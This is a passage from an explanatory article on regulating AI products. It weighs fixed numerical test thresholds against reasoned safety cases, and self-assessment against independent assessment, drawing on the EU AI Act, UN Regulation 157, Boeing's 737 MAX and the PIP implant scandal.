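| California's frontier AI law | Published risk assessment; no prescribed test | The developer | At release, then incident reports |
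| China's chatbot rules | Tests with fixed pass marks | The company or a hired tester, then the regulator | Before launch |

### Fixed numbers or a reasoned case

A fixed threshold holds every supplier to the same standard. A supplier cannot win approval by setting itself a lenient target, such as missing one person in 50, and buyers can compare products that passed the same test. Companies also know before they start what they have to achieve. Without a fixed threshold, approval may depend on how persuasively a supplier writes.

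Critics reply that no single number suits every use. Missing one person in 1,000 might be tolerable for a five-kilogram robot but unacceptable for one that pushes beds. A number also covers only what the test measures, and a company under pressure will improve its test results first, as Volkswagen did with emissions. For rare and serious harms, the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any test to confirm before release.

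A safety case can address such harms by combining several kinds of evidence, and it can cover dangers the lawmaker never thought of. But its value depends on the reviewer, as the Nimrod crash showed. An authority with few engineers may be unable to dispute a supplier's faulty argument.

The EU's newest AI prohibition sets no numerical threshold for compliance. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the amendment's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A tester could measure how often determined users succeed in producing them, but would not know whether one success in 1,000 attempts is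 rare enough to comply.

UN Regulation 157 combines the two approaches sensibly. It sets a formula for a danger everyone can describe and requires an audited argument for the rest. The AI Act could adopt part of this without fixing a threshold for every product. Its standards could prescribe a confidence level and require providers to publish the number of tests behind each accuracy figure. The two suppliers could still set different thresholds, but the hospital would see that one had tested 3,000 encounters and the other 150.

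### Self-assessment or independent assessment

Developers know their systems best, and Europe has too few qualified outsiders to examine every recruitment tool used there. Self-assessment is also faster and cheaper, which matters most to small companies. The AI Act backs self-assessment with fines and authorities that can demand documents and withdraw a product, though an authority usually has to suspect a problem before it acts.

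The company has a conflict of interest because it chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, but earns money only if the system passes. For some listed uses, it can also decide that its own system is not high-risk. It must document that decision and register the system, but the 2026 amendment reduced the information it has to register. New York's bias-audit law also let employers decide whether it applied to them, and few published an audit.

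The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the conflict of interest is serious even in a strictly regulated industry. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. A congressional investigation found that the regulator had delegated too much and that Boeing had withheld important information about the software. The crashes suggest that commercial pressure can do as much damage as confirmation bias. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020.

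An outside assessor does not guarantee a better result. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone to hundreds of thousands of women, although a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality management. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. Manufacturers also choose and pay their notified bodies, and the AI Act lets them choose any authorised one, so an assessor known to be strict could lose customers.

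Both cases suggest that access matters as much as independence. An assessor can check from the hospital robot's technical documents that 30,000 encounters without a miss support the claimed limit. With unannounced access to the hospital, the assessor could also lie down in the corridor to see whether the robot stops, and so find out whether those encounters included any patients on the floor.
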